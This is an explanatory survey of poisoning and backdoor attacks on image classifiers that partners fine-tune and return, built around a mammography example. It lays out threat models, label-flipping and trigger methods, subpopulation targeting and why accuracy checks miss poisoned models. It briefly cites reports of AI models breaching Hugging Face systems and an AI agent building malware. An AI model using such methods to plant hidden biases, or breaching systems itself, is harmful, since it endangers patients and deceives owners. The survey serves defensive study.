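# Poisoning attacks on deep learning models shared for incremental fine-tuning: what the attacker can do and wants

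## What happens when a model is shared for incremental fine-tuning?

A poisoning attack interferes with the training of a machine learning model so that the finished model gives wrong outputs. The attacker needs access to the training, which model owners sometimes give to others. For example, an organisation that has trained an image classifier may send it to partners, who continue training it on their own images and send it back. The owner benefits from data it could not have collected itself, but a dishonest partner can alter the model so that it scores as well as before on the owner's tests while misclassifying inputs the partner chooses.

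Suppose a hospital has trained a classifier to label breast masses as benign or malignant, using 20,000 images from its own mammograms (X-ray pictures of the breast). It sends the classifier to a second hospital, which has 1,500 such images from a different make of scanner. The second hospital trains the classifier further on those images and returns it. The first hospital is the owner and the second is the partner. *Poisoning-Attack Detection Using an Auto-encoder for Deep Learning Models* (El Moadine, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2023) describes the same loop of sharing and returning, and tests its method for spotting poisoned models on a network that detects breast masses in mammograms.

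### Classifiers, loss and fine-tuning

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers are now deep neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The last layer yields a probability for each class, and the most probable class is the prediction. The weights store what the network has learned in training. ResNet-50, the baseline image network in *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* (Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun, 2026), has about 25.6 million weights.

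Training sets the weights by means of labelled examples and a loss, a number that grows as the network's predictions depart from the labels. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. For a mass with the label "malignant", a predicted probability of 0.9 for that class gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Write θ for all the weights together and L(θ) for the average loss over the training examples. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises when that weight increases a little. A small move in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss:

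θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η scales the size of the move. Each update is called a gradient step, and training consists of very many steps, each usually based on a small batch of examples.

Consider a toy network with a single weight w = 0.5 and an input x = 2. Its predicted probability of "malignant" is 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), or about 0.73. If the label is malignant, the gradient is (0.73 − 1) × 2, or about −0.54. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.554 and the probability to 0.75. If the label is benign, the same rule lowers the weight to 0.354 and the probability to 0.67. In both cases the update moves the prediction towards the given label, whether or not that label is correct.

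Fine-tuning is the same procedure as ordinary training, except that it starts from the weights of a model somebody has already trained instead of random weights, and usually uses a small learning rate and far less data. *Deep Learning to Improve Breast Cancer Detection on Screening Mammography* fine-tuned four mammogram classifiers on a second image collection, INbreast, at a learning rate of 0.00001. It measured the result by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen cancer case above a randomly chosen case without cancer (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). With 79 images from 20 patients, the four models reached between 0.87 and 0.92, and with all 280 images from 72 patients, each reached 0.95. A partner as small as the second hospital in the example can therefore make a real contribution, and for the same reason a modest set of images is enough to change what a model does.

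Some writers use "fine-tuning" more narrowly. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, defines a fine-tuning setting in which only the final classification layer changes, while the earlier layers, which turn an image into features, stay fixed. But a partner who holds the whole model can update every weight.

### Why owners share models instead of collecting data

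A classifier trained at one hospital often does worse at another. *Federated learning in medicine* (Sheller, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) cites work in which networks relied on peculiarities of the hospital that supplied the images instead of the visible disease. The paper's own experiments tested models that outline brain tumours, using scans from ten institutions. The models were scored with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on only one institution's scans averaged 0.733 on held-out scans from the whole group, while a model trained on all the institutions' pooled scans reached 0.862.

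The losses in mammography can be larger than that gap might suggest. Gabbualoy and colleagues fine-tuned five kinds of network on digitised film mammograms from the United States and tested them, without further training, on collections from China, India and the United Kingdom. Every model lost between 0.165 and 0.320 in AUC. At a threshold that correctly cleared 95% of the cases without cancer, the models caught 31% to 47% of cancers in the American collection and 11% to 22% in the others. The collections differ in several respects, including the detector technology and the proportion of malignant cases, so the losses cannot be attributed to the patients or the scanners alone. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reported a smaller average loss of 0.12 in tests on images from Emory University and the company iCAD.

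Local fine-tuning can repair such a loss. In *NYU Breast Cancer Screening Classifier (NYU1/NYU2) retrained on BreastScreen SA data*, Condon, Trinh and colleagues (2024) describe retraining a New York University classifier on images from the South Australian screening programme. Gabbualoy and colleagues report that the AUC of one version had dropped from 0.83 to 0.76 on the Australian images and recovered to 0.84 only after local fine-tuning. In *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging*, Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues (2021) point out that new scanners and imaging protocols make a model outdated even where it once worked well, which gives the owner a reason to repeat the process.

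Collaborators share the model instead of pooling their images for training. Sheller and colleagues argue that pooling does not scale to many collaborators, especially across borders, because of privacy, technical obstacles and disputes over who owns the data. Commercial holders also have a reason to keep their images private, since labelled collections are assets; iCAD's is proprietary. Sharing the model still discloses much less than sharing the images. However, an outsider may be able to reconstruct some training data from a model's weights, a risk that Sheller and colleagues list among the open problems.

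### The loop, and what an honest partner changes

El Moadine and colleagues describe a loop in which the owner trains a model on its own data and shares it with other users, who train it on theirs and return it. The owner can then use the returned model and send it out again. El Moadine and colleagues classify this as incremental learning, which means updating a model in successive rounds as new data or new classes arrive, without retraining from scratch. Much of the research literature calls it continual learning. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) distinguish domain-incremental problems, where the question stays the same and the inputs change, from class-incremental ones, where the list of classes grows. The two hospitals have a domain-incremental problem, because benign and malignant mean the same in both and only the scanner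 and the patients differ. If the partner's images included a type of lesion that the owner's model had no class for, the problem would be class-incremental.

Training a network on new data alone can make it lose earlier abilities. The gradient steps that lower the loss on the new examples are likely to push the weights away from the values that suited the old ones. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 found that simple networks lost most of what they had learned after even a little training on a separate set of data, a phenomenon since called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers had expected some forgetting, but Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that it might be mild, because the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. Limited network capacity does not explain the forgetting, since, as van de Ven and colleagues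 note, the same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together.

Rehearsal, also called replay, makes use of that observation. The trainer keeps some old examples, or a second model that can generate imitations of them, and adds their loss to the loss on the new data:

L_total(θ) = L_current(θ) + L_replay(θ)

Each step then has to account for both sets. The stored set can be fairly small, since keeping an ability takes less training than acquiring it. Perkonigg and colleagues used a version of this for medical images, storing a varied subset of past examples and updating it as the incoming images changed.

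Rehearsal is difficult in the share-and-return loop because the old images belong to the owner and the new ones to the partner. Unless the owner sends some of its images with the model, the partner has nothing to rehearse, though it can still use methods that need no old data. One method penalises moving the weights away from their starting values, with a heavier penalty on the weights that seem to matter most for the old task. Another runs the new images through the shared model first, then penalises the updated model for departing from those outputs. With both methods, less forgetting often means less ability to learn from the new images. The owner also cannot retrain from scratch on the old and new data together, as companies tend to do when they want to be safe, because it does not have the new data.

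An honest partner may therefore return a model that is better on the partner's images and slightly worse on the owner's. The owner has to expect some change, which makes it harder to decide whether to accept the model. It has the weights it sent out, the weights that came back, and its own images, so it can run an acceptance test, such as measuring the returned model's accuracy on images it kept out of training. It cannot see the partner's images or labels, and it has to rely on the partner's account of the training. The owner can learn little by comparing the two sets of weights directly, because honest fine-tuning changes them too, and the relation between a network's weights and its behaviour is so complex that even specialists find it very hard to estimate which weights matter for a given task.

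### Poisoned data, poisoned models and backdoors

El Moadine and colleagues describe a simple attack on this loop, in which the partner changes the labels of some of its training examples and then fine-tunes the shared model on them. The returned model misclassifies images that resemble the relabelled ones but still does well on others. In the invented example, the second hospital might mark a certain kind of malignant mass as benign in its 1,500 images and leave the other labels unchanged. El Moadine and colleagues also propose a detector for such models, based on an auto-encoder (a network trained to reproduce its own input).

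Relabelling is a form of data poisoning, in which the attacker biases a model by changing its training examples or labels. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the training procedure or the weights themselves, with or without false data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. To plant one through the data, an attacker adds the trigger to some training images and gives them a label of the attacker's choice. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label and assigns the label to any later image that contains the trigger. Relabelling, as El Moadine and colleagues describe it, needs no trigger at the time of use, since the images the model misclassifies are ordinary ones.

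Cinà and colleagues classify the danger by who controls which part of the training. A user who fine-tunes a model personally, but with data or a starting model from an untrusted source, controls only the training procedure. A user who pays an outside firm to do the training supplies the data and can check the resulting model's accuracy on separate data, but doesn't control the procedure. The partner in the share-and-return loop fits neither case because it supplies the new data and also runs the training, so it can carry out both data poisoning and model poisoning.

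The setting most similar to this loop is federated learning, where a server sends the current model to many clients at once, each client trains it on its own data, and the server merges the results into the next version. Here too, the server does not see the clients' data. *FedCAM*, by Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues, studies attacks in which a malicious client tries to make the merged model misclassify a set of inputs that the client chose in advance. The server usually averages the clients' weights in proportion to their numbers of examples, so if ten clients have equal amounts of data, a malicious client's weights make up a tenth of the average in each round. By contrast, when the first hospital adopts the model that the second one returns, it uses the second hospital's weights without any averaging.

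## Who is the attacker, and what can they know and change?

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and what limits them. Poisoning research needs one because a result holds only for the kind of attacker the experiment assumed. For example, someone who can only slip a few images into a partner's collection can't use an attack that requires the model's full weights, and even careful screening of images won't stop a partner who edits the weights.

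Cinà and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, capability and strategy (how the attacker constructs the poisoned data). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sorts attacks by goal, capability, knowledge and the stage of learning at which they occur. NIST revises the document periodically, and the March 2025 edition was still current in November 2026.

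### Goal, knowledge, capability and constraints

Both frameworks recognise three kinds of security violation that an attacker may seek. An availability violation makes the system useless or unreliable for its legitimate users. An integrity violation leaves the system running normally but makes it give outputs that suit the attacker. A privacy violation reveals information about the system, its users or its data. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which poisoning made it easier to infer properties of a training set, though Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack on privacy. A partner who wants the owner's classifier to miss certain cancers seeks an integrity violation. The inputs this partner wants misclassified are the target set, and the wrong class is the target label. Either can be narrow or broad.

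Cinà and colleagues consider the attacker's knowledge of the training data, the model and the inputs that the model should later misclassify. They found that earlier work had not made this last item explicit, although some attacks depend on it. An attack designed around particular images is unlikely to work on other images, even of the same class. To use such an attack to have one patient's mass classified as benign, a partner would need that patient's mammogram before training starts.

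Vassilev and colleagues define three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between. One of the taxonomy's gray-box examples, an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data, is close to the position of a partner in the share-and-return loop.

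The white-box definition also covers knowledge of the defences. Vassilev and colleagues describe research that circumvented 13 existing defences against evasion, in which an attacker alters an input at the time of use. The researchers recommended testing new defences against attacks designed with the defence in mind. An owner's acceptance test may therefore work only as long as the partner doesn't know what it contains. The owner should consider what the attacker knows about the acceptance test, as well as about the shared weights, the architecture, and the owner's training data and test set.

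The NIST taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control training data, by inserting or changing examples, or control the model, by changing its parameters or sending malicious updates in federated learning. Control of the source code covers the training algorithm and any outside software libraries it uses. Control of the test data means altering the inputs the finished model receives. An attacker with query access can only submit inputs and see the predictions. The sixth entry, the label limit, is a restriction on attackers who can supply examples but cannot choose their labels. Cinà and colleagues grade attacks by the share of the training data the attacker manipulates, calling up to 10% small and up to 30% medium.

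A backdoor is useless unless its trigger appears in an input, so it matters a good deal whether a partner can control the test data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. The second hospital in the running example can add a small mark to its own training images, but it does not handle the mammograms that the first hospital later feeds to the classifier, so it would need an accomplice there or a trigger that already occurs in the images. Attackers who supply their own inputs do not have this difficulty. For example, Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on face recognition that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers, which the attacker can wear. An attacker can also avoid the problem by relabelling ordinary images, because that requires no added trigger.

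The main constraint on the attacker is the owner's acceptance test. A dishonest firm that trains models for customers faces a similar accuracy check. Cinà and colleagues conclude that a model with generally low accuracy would fail it, which rules out ordinary attacks on availability. (Some of the same researchers have designed an attack that damages availability by slowing the model's predictions instead.) The check is stricter for a partner, because the owner already has a working classifier and can keep using it if the returned one disappoints, whereas a customer without a model may be tempted to accept a mediocre one.

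The attacker also cannot change the images in the owner's test set or decide what the owner does after the test. The owner may use the returned model immediately, train it further, combine it with models from other partners, or send it out for another round. An attacker who needs the bias to last has to plan for all of these without knowing which will happen.

### Dishonest partners, intruders and outsiders

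El Moadine and colleagues describe an attack by the partner itself. But an honest partner can also return a poisoned model if an intruder has broken into its systems or an outsider has slipped bad examples into its data. The owner receives a biased model in each case, but the attackers differ greatly in what they know and how much they can change.

A dishonest partner receives the model's weights and architecture, since fine-tuning requires them, but none of the owner's training images except any sent for rehearsal. It can partly make up for this with its own or public images. It can also run the same images through the shared model and its altered version to check that the two agree wherever it wants no visible change. This check is imperfect when the two hospitals use different scanners, because the altered model may still do well on the partner's images but lose some accuracy on the owner's,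 which the partner cannot measure directly. Its knowledge of the acceptance test depends on what the owner has disclosed, although any partner can guess that the test includes accuracy on held-out images.

The dishonest partner controls the new examples, their labels, the training procedure and the returned weights. Much of the research on poisoning assumes a weaker attacker. Vassilev and colleagues explain that targeted poisoning is simple for an attacker who controls the labels, because inserting several examples with the target label is enough to teach the model the wrong answer. Researchers have therefore mostly studied targeted poisoning in the clean-label setting, where somebody else assigns the labels and the attacker has to disguise the attack in the images. These more elaborate methods are useful to a dishonest partner only if someone will inspect its data.

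How much an intruder can do depends on which of the partner's machines they reach. With access to the image archive, they can alter images or labels before training starts, even if they never see the model. Access to the training server gives them nearly all the powers of a dishonest partner. They could also leave the data and training alone and swap the finished model file before it reaches the owner. Cinà and colleagues also mention this "man-in-the-middle" position. A digital signature on the file would expose a swap made after the partner signs it, but not an earlier one.

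An intruder has to deceive the partner as well as the owner. An honest partner will probably test the fine-tuned model on its own images, which it knows well, before sending it back. The model then has to pass the owner's test on a different set of images.

An outsider has no access to the partner's systems, so they have to get poisoned examples into the data the partner collects. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists open datasets, material collected automatically from the web and data bought from vendors as ways to do this. It argues that inspecting every example is impractical because deep learning datasets are so large and varied. A partner with 1,500 mammograms could inspect them all, but this would not help much if the labels look correct and the changes to the images are too small for a radiologist to see.

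An outsider who labels images for the partner as a contractor can flip the labels directly, but one who only donates images that radiologists label later is limited to clean-label attacks. The outsider probably also controls only a small share of the images. If the second hospital takes 30 of its 1,500 images from a source the outsider controls, the share is 2%, well within what Cinà and colleagues call small.

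Outsiders usually do not know the model either. According to Cinà and colleagues, attackers commonly collect similar data, train a substitute model on it, and design poisoned examples against the substitute, hoping that they also work on the real model. Under fairly mild conditions, such attacks do transfer with high probability. *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?* tested an even less informed attacker, who could see only the model's predicted labels, could not interact with it, and had no data in common with its training or test sets. The attack targeted the stored examples that class-incremental models use for rehearsal, and it still revealed significant vulnerabilities. So an attacker may not need the model's weights if their examples get into the training data.

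The table compares the three attackers. The intruder's entries are for partial access, because an intruder with complete access differs from a dishonest partner only in having to hide from the partner.

| | Dishonest partner | Intruder in an honest partner's systems | Outsider who supplies examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the shared weights? | Yes | If they reach a machine that holds the model | No, unless the model is public |
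| Knows the architecture? | Yes | If they reach the model or its documentation | Perhaps, from publications |
| Knows the owner's training data? | No, apart from images sent for rehearsal or recovered from the weights | No, with the same exceptions | No |
| Knows the owner's test set? | No, but may hold similar images | No, but may find similar images | No, but may hold similar public images |
| Knows the acceptance test? | As far as the owner discloses it | As far as the partner's records describe it | Usually not |
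| Controls the fine-tuning data? | All of it, including labels | Whatever they can edit | A small share, often without the labels |
| Controls the training procedure? | Yes | If they reach the training server | No |
| Controls the returned weights? | Yes, all of them | If they can replace the file | Only through the effect of their examples |

The last rows of the table can also be put as a formula. Write θ_s for the weights of the shared model and θ_r for those of the returned model. The outsider chooses a set of bad examples P, which the honest partner unknowingly mixes with its own examples D:

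θ_r = Train(θ_s, D ∪ P)

Here Train is the partner's ordinary fine-tuning procedure. The outsider is limited to models that this procedure produces from mostly honest data. A dishonest partner can choose P, D and Train, or skip the formula and set θ_r to any values it likes. Either attack succeeds only if the owner accepts θ_r and the accepted model gives the target label to the target set.

This difference affects which safeguards are worth having. For example, an owner might ask the partner for a full account of its training and check it for consistency. That could catch a dishonest partner who is careless, but it is much less useful against an outsider, because the partner's account will be honest and accurate.

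### How the partner differs from other poisoning attackers

Much of the literature concerns attackers outside the share-and-return loop, and the results do not always carry over. The publisher of a poisoned pre-trained model (a model that others download and adapt) also writes every weight, and has the advantage over a partner that the downloader usually has no earlier version to compare, whereas the owner has the one it sent out. However, the publisher may not know who will use the model, which classes they will want or what data they will fine-tune it on, and the bias has to survive that fine-tuning. A partner knows the task and the classes, starts with a model that already does the task well, and the owner may use its version without further training.

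Vassilev and colleagues classify the publisher's attack as supply-chain poisoning and call designing models that withstand it a critical open problem. One proposed remedy is program verification, a way of proving that software behaves as specified, but the randomness in training makes this hard to apply. Owners face the same difficulty with a partner's training, and they cannot repeat that training to check it because they lack the partner's data.

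A client in federated learning knows roughly as much as a partner, but the server dilutes the client's update by averaging it with others. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks on the general accuracy of a federated model usually require control of a large percentage of the clients. A single partner could easily ruin the accuracy of the model it returns, but the owner would then reject that model.

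Federated servers also have a means of defence that an owner with a single partner lacks. Most of the defences that Vassilev and colleagues discuss try to identify malicious updates and exclude them before averaging. A server with many clients can compare their updates and look for ones that stand out. An owner who receives one model from one partner has only the shared model to compare it with. (Even the federated defences can fail, because a determined attacker can add constraints to the attack so that the malicious update escapes them.)

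The contributor of web data has the least control over any particular model. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used to train large models. Such a contributor can affect many models at once, but does not know which developers will use the data, how they will filter it or what they will mix with it. The outsider in the share-and-return loop may know more. Someone who knows that a hospital fine-tunes on images from a certain public collection can target that collection, and their examples will make up a larger share of 1,500 images than of several million.

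The federated setting is therefore a good guide to what a partner knows, while the pre-trained model setting is a better guide to how much of the model the partner can change. Neither quite matches the partner's position, so an owner needs some care when applying results from either to its own arrangement.

### Are there real cases?

Vassilev and colleagues point out that poisoning attacks are difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over the training, but they list three documented cases. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay less than 24 hours after its release, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison the Gmail spam filter so that other malicious emails would get through. Attackers also submitted many similar, but not identical, samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal,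 a service that checks files for malware, to make it misclassify that family. Cinà and colleagues add further examples, including extremists who uploaded mislabelled pictures to skew Google's image search.

VirusTotal is the closest of these cases to a deliberately biased classifier, since the attackers wanted specific errors on a specific set of inputs. But they caused these errors by contributing examples, like the outsider in the table, rather than by returning an altered model. The cases do share repeated updating with the share-and-return loop. In the three that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the operators kept updating the system on new inputs after its release, and the attackers relied on those updates.

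Sharing a model removes the obstacle that Vassilev and colleagues emphasise, because the owner gives the partner control of the training. It is still uncertain why a partner would want to abuse that control. The attackers on Gmail and VirusTotal had an obvious motive, since their own emails and files had to pass the classifier, but it is harder to see what one hospital would gain from making another hospital miss cancers. A dishonest partner is more plausible where the partner, or somebody who pays it, will later submit inputs to the owner's model, as with two banks that share a fraud detector. Unlike an anonymous contributor, the partner also risks being identified, because an owner who discovers the bias will have few suspects.

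Incidents in 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model for others to download, show that attackers do use shared models, though mostly for purposes other than poisoning. In May, the security firm HiddenLayer found a repository that delivered malware designed to steal passwords and other data. The repository imitated an OpenAI model that detects and redacts personal information in text. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it appeared to have over 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a figure that HiddenLayer thought was almost certainly inflated. The Hacker News (2026) reports that further analysis found six more repositories with similar code, and that Hugging Face disabled access to the imitation.

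Two more cases followed in November. On 24 November, researchers at the software security firm JFrog found a fake language model whose files contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 related repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Three days later, Düzgün (2026) reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site had found five malicious language models with 2,428 downloads in total. The count had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed them on 29 November, according to the Hong Kong news report *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026). Düzgün's title counts downloads as victims. Loading the files did no harm by itself, as ThreatRoundup's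 *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains, so the number of infected computers was probably lower.

In three of the five models, a particular phrase in the user's message set off the attack, as in a backdoor, but the trigger was in a small script that comes with the model and prepares its input. Düzgün also released a tool that can rebuild a clean file with identical weights. The attackers in these cases wanted control of the user's computer and did not need to train a model to give wrong predictions.

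Neither the cases that Vassilev and colleagues list nor these reports from 2026 include a confirmed example of a classifier that someone deliberately biased and then shared or returned to its owner. This is weak evidence that it has never happened. The November scan examined 572,184 of the scripts without running the models, so it could not have detected biased weights, and image classifiers do not normally have such scripts. Malware also leaves recognisable traces, such as a program file or a suspicious network address, whereas a poisoned classifier produces errors that look like ordinary mistakes, such as missing an unusual kind of tumour, which a hospital is unlikely to blame on sabotage.

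Tools that inspect weights cannot yet reliably determine whether a model contains a backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a test of one scanner, run by its developers, on 22 language models and related files, five of which contained a backdoor. The scanner correctly identified four of the five and marked the fifth, along with all 17 clean items, as "suspicious". Such a tool may confirm some backdoors, but an owner could not use it to establish that a model is safe. The developers had also refined the scanner's rule on these same items, so the results do not predict how often it would succeed on new ones.

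The 2026 incidents are more useful as evidence about intruders. Security staff who install a model from a hub, or a researcher who tries one on a work computer, could let an attacker into an otherwise honest organisation. In July, researchers at Zafran Security disclosed flaws in a widely used Hugging Face library that let malicious repositories run code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. The maintainers had released a corrected version in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* also describes a break-in shortly before, in which OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's production systems, but it mentions no altered weights. After the May incident, HiddenLayer told affected users to replace their cloud access tokens and remote login keys. An intruder could use such stolen credentials to enter a partner's training server and change labels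 or replace a model before the partner returned it, though none of these reports describes anyone doing so.

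## What does the attacker want, and why does overall accuracy not reveal it?

The attacker usually wants the returned model to give the target label to every input in the target set and to classify all other inputs as well as an honestly fine-tuned model would. The owner's simplest acceptance test measures overall accuracy, the share of the test set that the model classifies correctly. A poisoned model will often pass this test because few or none of the test images belong to the target set.

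### The goal in formal terms

Write f_s(x) for the class that the shared model assigns to an input x, and f_r(x) for the class that the returned model assigns to it. T is the target set and t is the target label. In its simplest form, the attacker's goal is:

f_r(x) = t for every x in T

f_r(x) = f_s(x) for every x outside T

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker's goal is to change the prediction for a single image from its true class to one particular wrong class while keeping all other predictions the same.

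If predictions outside T stayed exactly the same, the second hospital would return a classifier that does no better on images from its own scanner, and the first hospital would have no reason to adopt it. An attacker in the share-and-return loop does better to imitate honest fine-tuning, so the condition should replace f_s with f_h, the model that the partner would have returned if it had trained honestly.

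*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) measures an attack by comparing a model trained with the poisoned examples to one trained without them. The rise in the error rate inside the target set is the target damage, and the rise outside it is the collateral damage. A partner can estimate both by running an honest fine-tuning alongside the poisoned one. The owner cannot, because it has neither the partner's data nor the honestly fine-tuned model.

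Some definitions are less strict about inputs outside T. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers an attacker who edits the weights directly, and requires only that the loss on clean inputs stay close to zero. It also looks for the smallest weight change that produces the wrong answer, which makes sense if the victim still has the original weights.

Definitions also differ on whether the wrong answer has to be a particular one. Cinà and colleagues call an attack error-specific if the attacker wants a certain wrong class, and error-generic if any wrong class will do. The distinction doesn't matter in the mammography example, because "benign" is the only wrong answer for a malignant mass. With ten classes it matters a good deal, and little can be inferred about one kind of attack from the success rate of the other.

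### What the attacker can target

The narrowest target is a single input. For example, the second hospital might want the first hospital's classifier to label one patient's malignant mass as benign. Xu and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. They took 100 pictures of planes and tried to make networks misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes, by slightly changing 1% of the training images without altering their labels. They trained eight networks for each of the 900 attacks, and the attacks succeeded in 78.94% of the networks on average.

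Individual attacks varied widely around that average. In 58.67% of them, all eight networks gave the target label, and in 17.44%, fewer than 40% of the networks did. Success depended partly on how consistently networks classified the picture correctly in ordinary training. The success rate was 47.28% for pictures of planes that networks had classified correctly almost throughout training, and 93.83% for those they had often got wrong. The target label also mattered. For pictures of birds, the average success rate was 60% with the hardest label and 84% with the easiest.

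An attacker targeting one particular patient therefore can't rely on an average. But the attacker in these experiments could not change labels or control the training, and a dishonest partner can do both. The partner also has the patient's image and the finished model, so it can check whether the attack has worked before it returns anything.

A larger target is every input of one class, which Zhao and Lao (2020) call the victim class. In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, they give the example of a military image classifier that fails to recognise missiles but still classifies everything else correctly. Their experiments resemble the share-and-return loop in one respect, because they start with a trained network and continue training all its layers on a partly poisoned set.

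In Zhao and Lao's CIFAR-10 test, the victim class was "truck", the wrong label was "airplane", and half of the fine-tuning images were poisoned. The network's accuracy on trucks fell by 51.14 percentage points, while the largest loss in any other class was 5.27 points, for deer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, accuracy on the victim class fell by 62 points, but they found it harder to avoid harming the other classes.

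*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) narrows the aim further, making the model mistake one class for one other class, for instance so that a factory's inspection system reports cracked parts as sound. This is meant to limit the harm to the classifier's main task, but it does so much less in a two-class problem. Nobody would accept a mammogram classifier that calls every malignant mass benign, so the second hospital would have to target only part of a class.

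The obvious choice is a subpopulation, a group of inputs that resemble one another. The relabelling attack that El Moadine and colleagues describe targets such a group, which in the running example might be malignant masses with smooth outlines. Jagielski and colleagues define the group by a filter function, which returns 1 for members and 0 for all other inputs. If the function selects one image, it is a single-input attack, and if it selects every possible input, the attack simply lowers accuracy.

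Jagielski and colleagues tried two ways for the attacker to write the rule. The first uses annotations, such as age or lesion type, and targets every example with a certain value. They tested it on census-style records instead of images, attacking a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model's accuracy for Black women with a high-school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. The second method needs no annotations. The attacker runs similar images through a trained network, clusters them by their values in a hidden layer, and picks a cluster.

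Attacks on clusters usually did more damage. With the larger of the two CIFAR-10 networks, Jagielski and colleagues added 126 relabelled images to 25,000 clean ones and raised the error rate on one cluster by about 74 percentage points. With a network that classifies photographs of faces by gender, 29 relabelled images among 7,000 raised the error rate on one cluster by 50 points. These were the worst-hit clusters out of 100. Others were hard to attack, and none fell to zero accuracy, even when the attacker added two poisoned images for every clean one in the cluster.

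The quality of the clusters depends on the network that produces them. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, the five worst-hit clusters lost about 62 points on average when the attacker built them with a network of the same design, and about 16 points when the attacker used a different design. An outsider would often have only a network of a different design. A dishonest partner would have an advantage over both of these attackers, since it can cluster images with the shared model itself.

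A subpopulation attack has to work on images the attacker has never seen. As *Fragile Giants* (2024) puts it, the adversary targets a distribution instead of isolated points. Jagielski and colleagues therefore measured the damage only on test images they had kept out of the attack. They criticise earlier researchers who made a model misclassify green cars but checked only the green cars they had picked in advance. The difference matters to the second hospital, which wants the error to occur on the first hospital's future patients.

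Similar images are also easier to attack together than unrelated ones. Jagielski and colleagues targeted sets of 30 CIFAR-10 pictures with Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters training images but leaves their labels correct. It changed the model's predictions for 13.4% of the pictures when all 30 came from one cluster and 7.2% when they were chosen at random from one class. Both rates are low, which suggests that an attacker who cannot change labels struggles to target much more than a single picture.

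Finally, the target can be any input that carries a trigger. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), a function computes a slightly different trigger for each image, so someone comparing the poisoned images might not find a common mark. The attacker can turn any image into a target by adding a trigger, but an ordinary image is not a target unless it happens to contain one naturally.

Attacks that only lower accuracy target every input, so they don't have to preserve the model's performance on any of them. Zhao and Lao report an attack on ImageNet that lowered a network's accuracy from 74.87% to 6.73% and made it assign 85.60% of the images from other classes to one chosen class. The model's owner could discover the problem with a single accuracy measurement.

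Poisoning can also make a model leak its training data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) inserted eight poisoned examples into CIFAR-10, which raised their rate of correctly detecting that a particular image was in the training set from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of the target set that the model assigns to the target label:

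attack success rate = (number of x in T with f_r(x) = t) / (number of x in T)

What this means in practice depends on the target, as the table sets out.

| Target | Example | Attack success rate | Presence in an ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | One patient's mammogram | 0 or 1 for a given model; researchers average over repeated training runs | One image at most |
| One class | All trucks | Share of the class's test images that receive the target label | The class's usual share, such as 10% |
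| Subpopulation | Malignant masses with smooth outlines | Share of unseen images from the group that receive the target label | Small, and possibly none |
| Inputs with a trigger | Any image with an added mark | Share of images with the trigger that receive the target label, leaving out those that truly belong to that class | Normally none |

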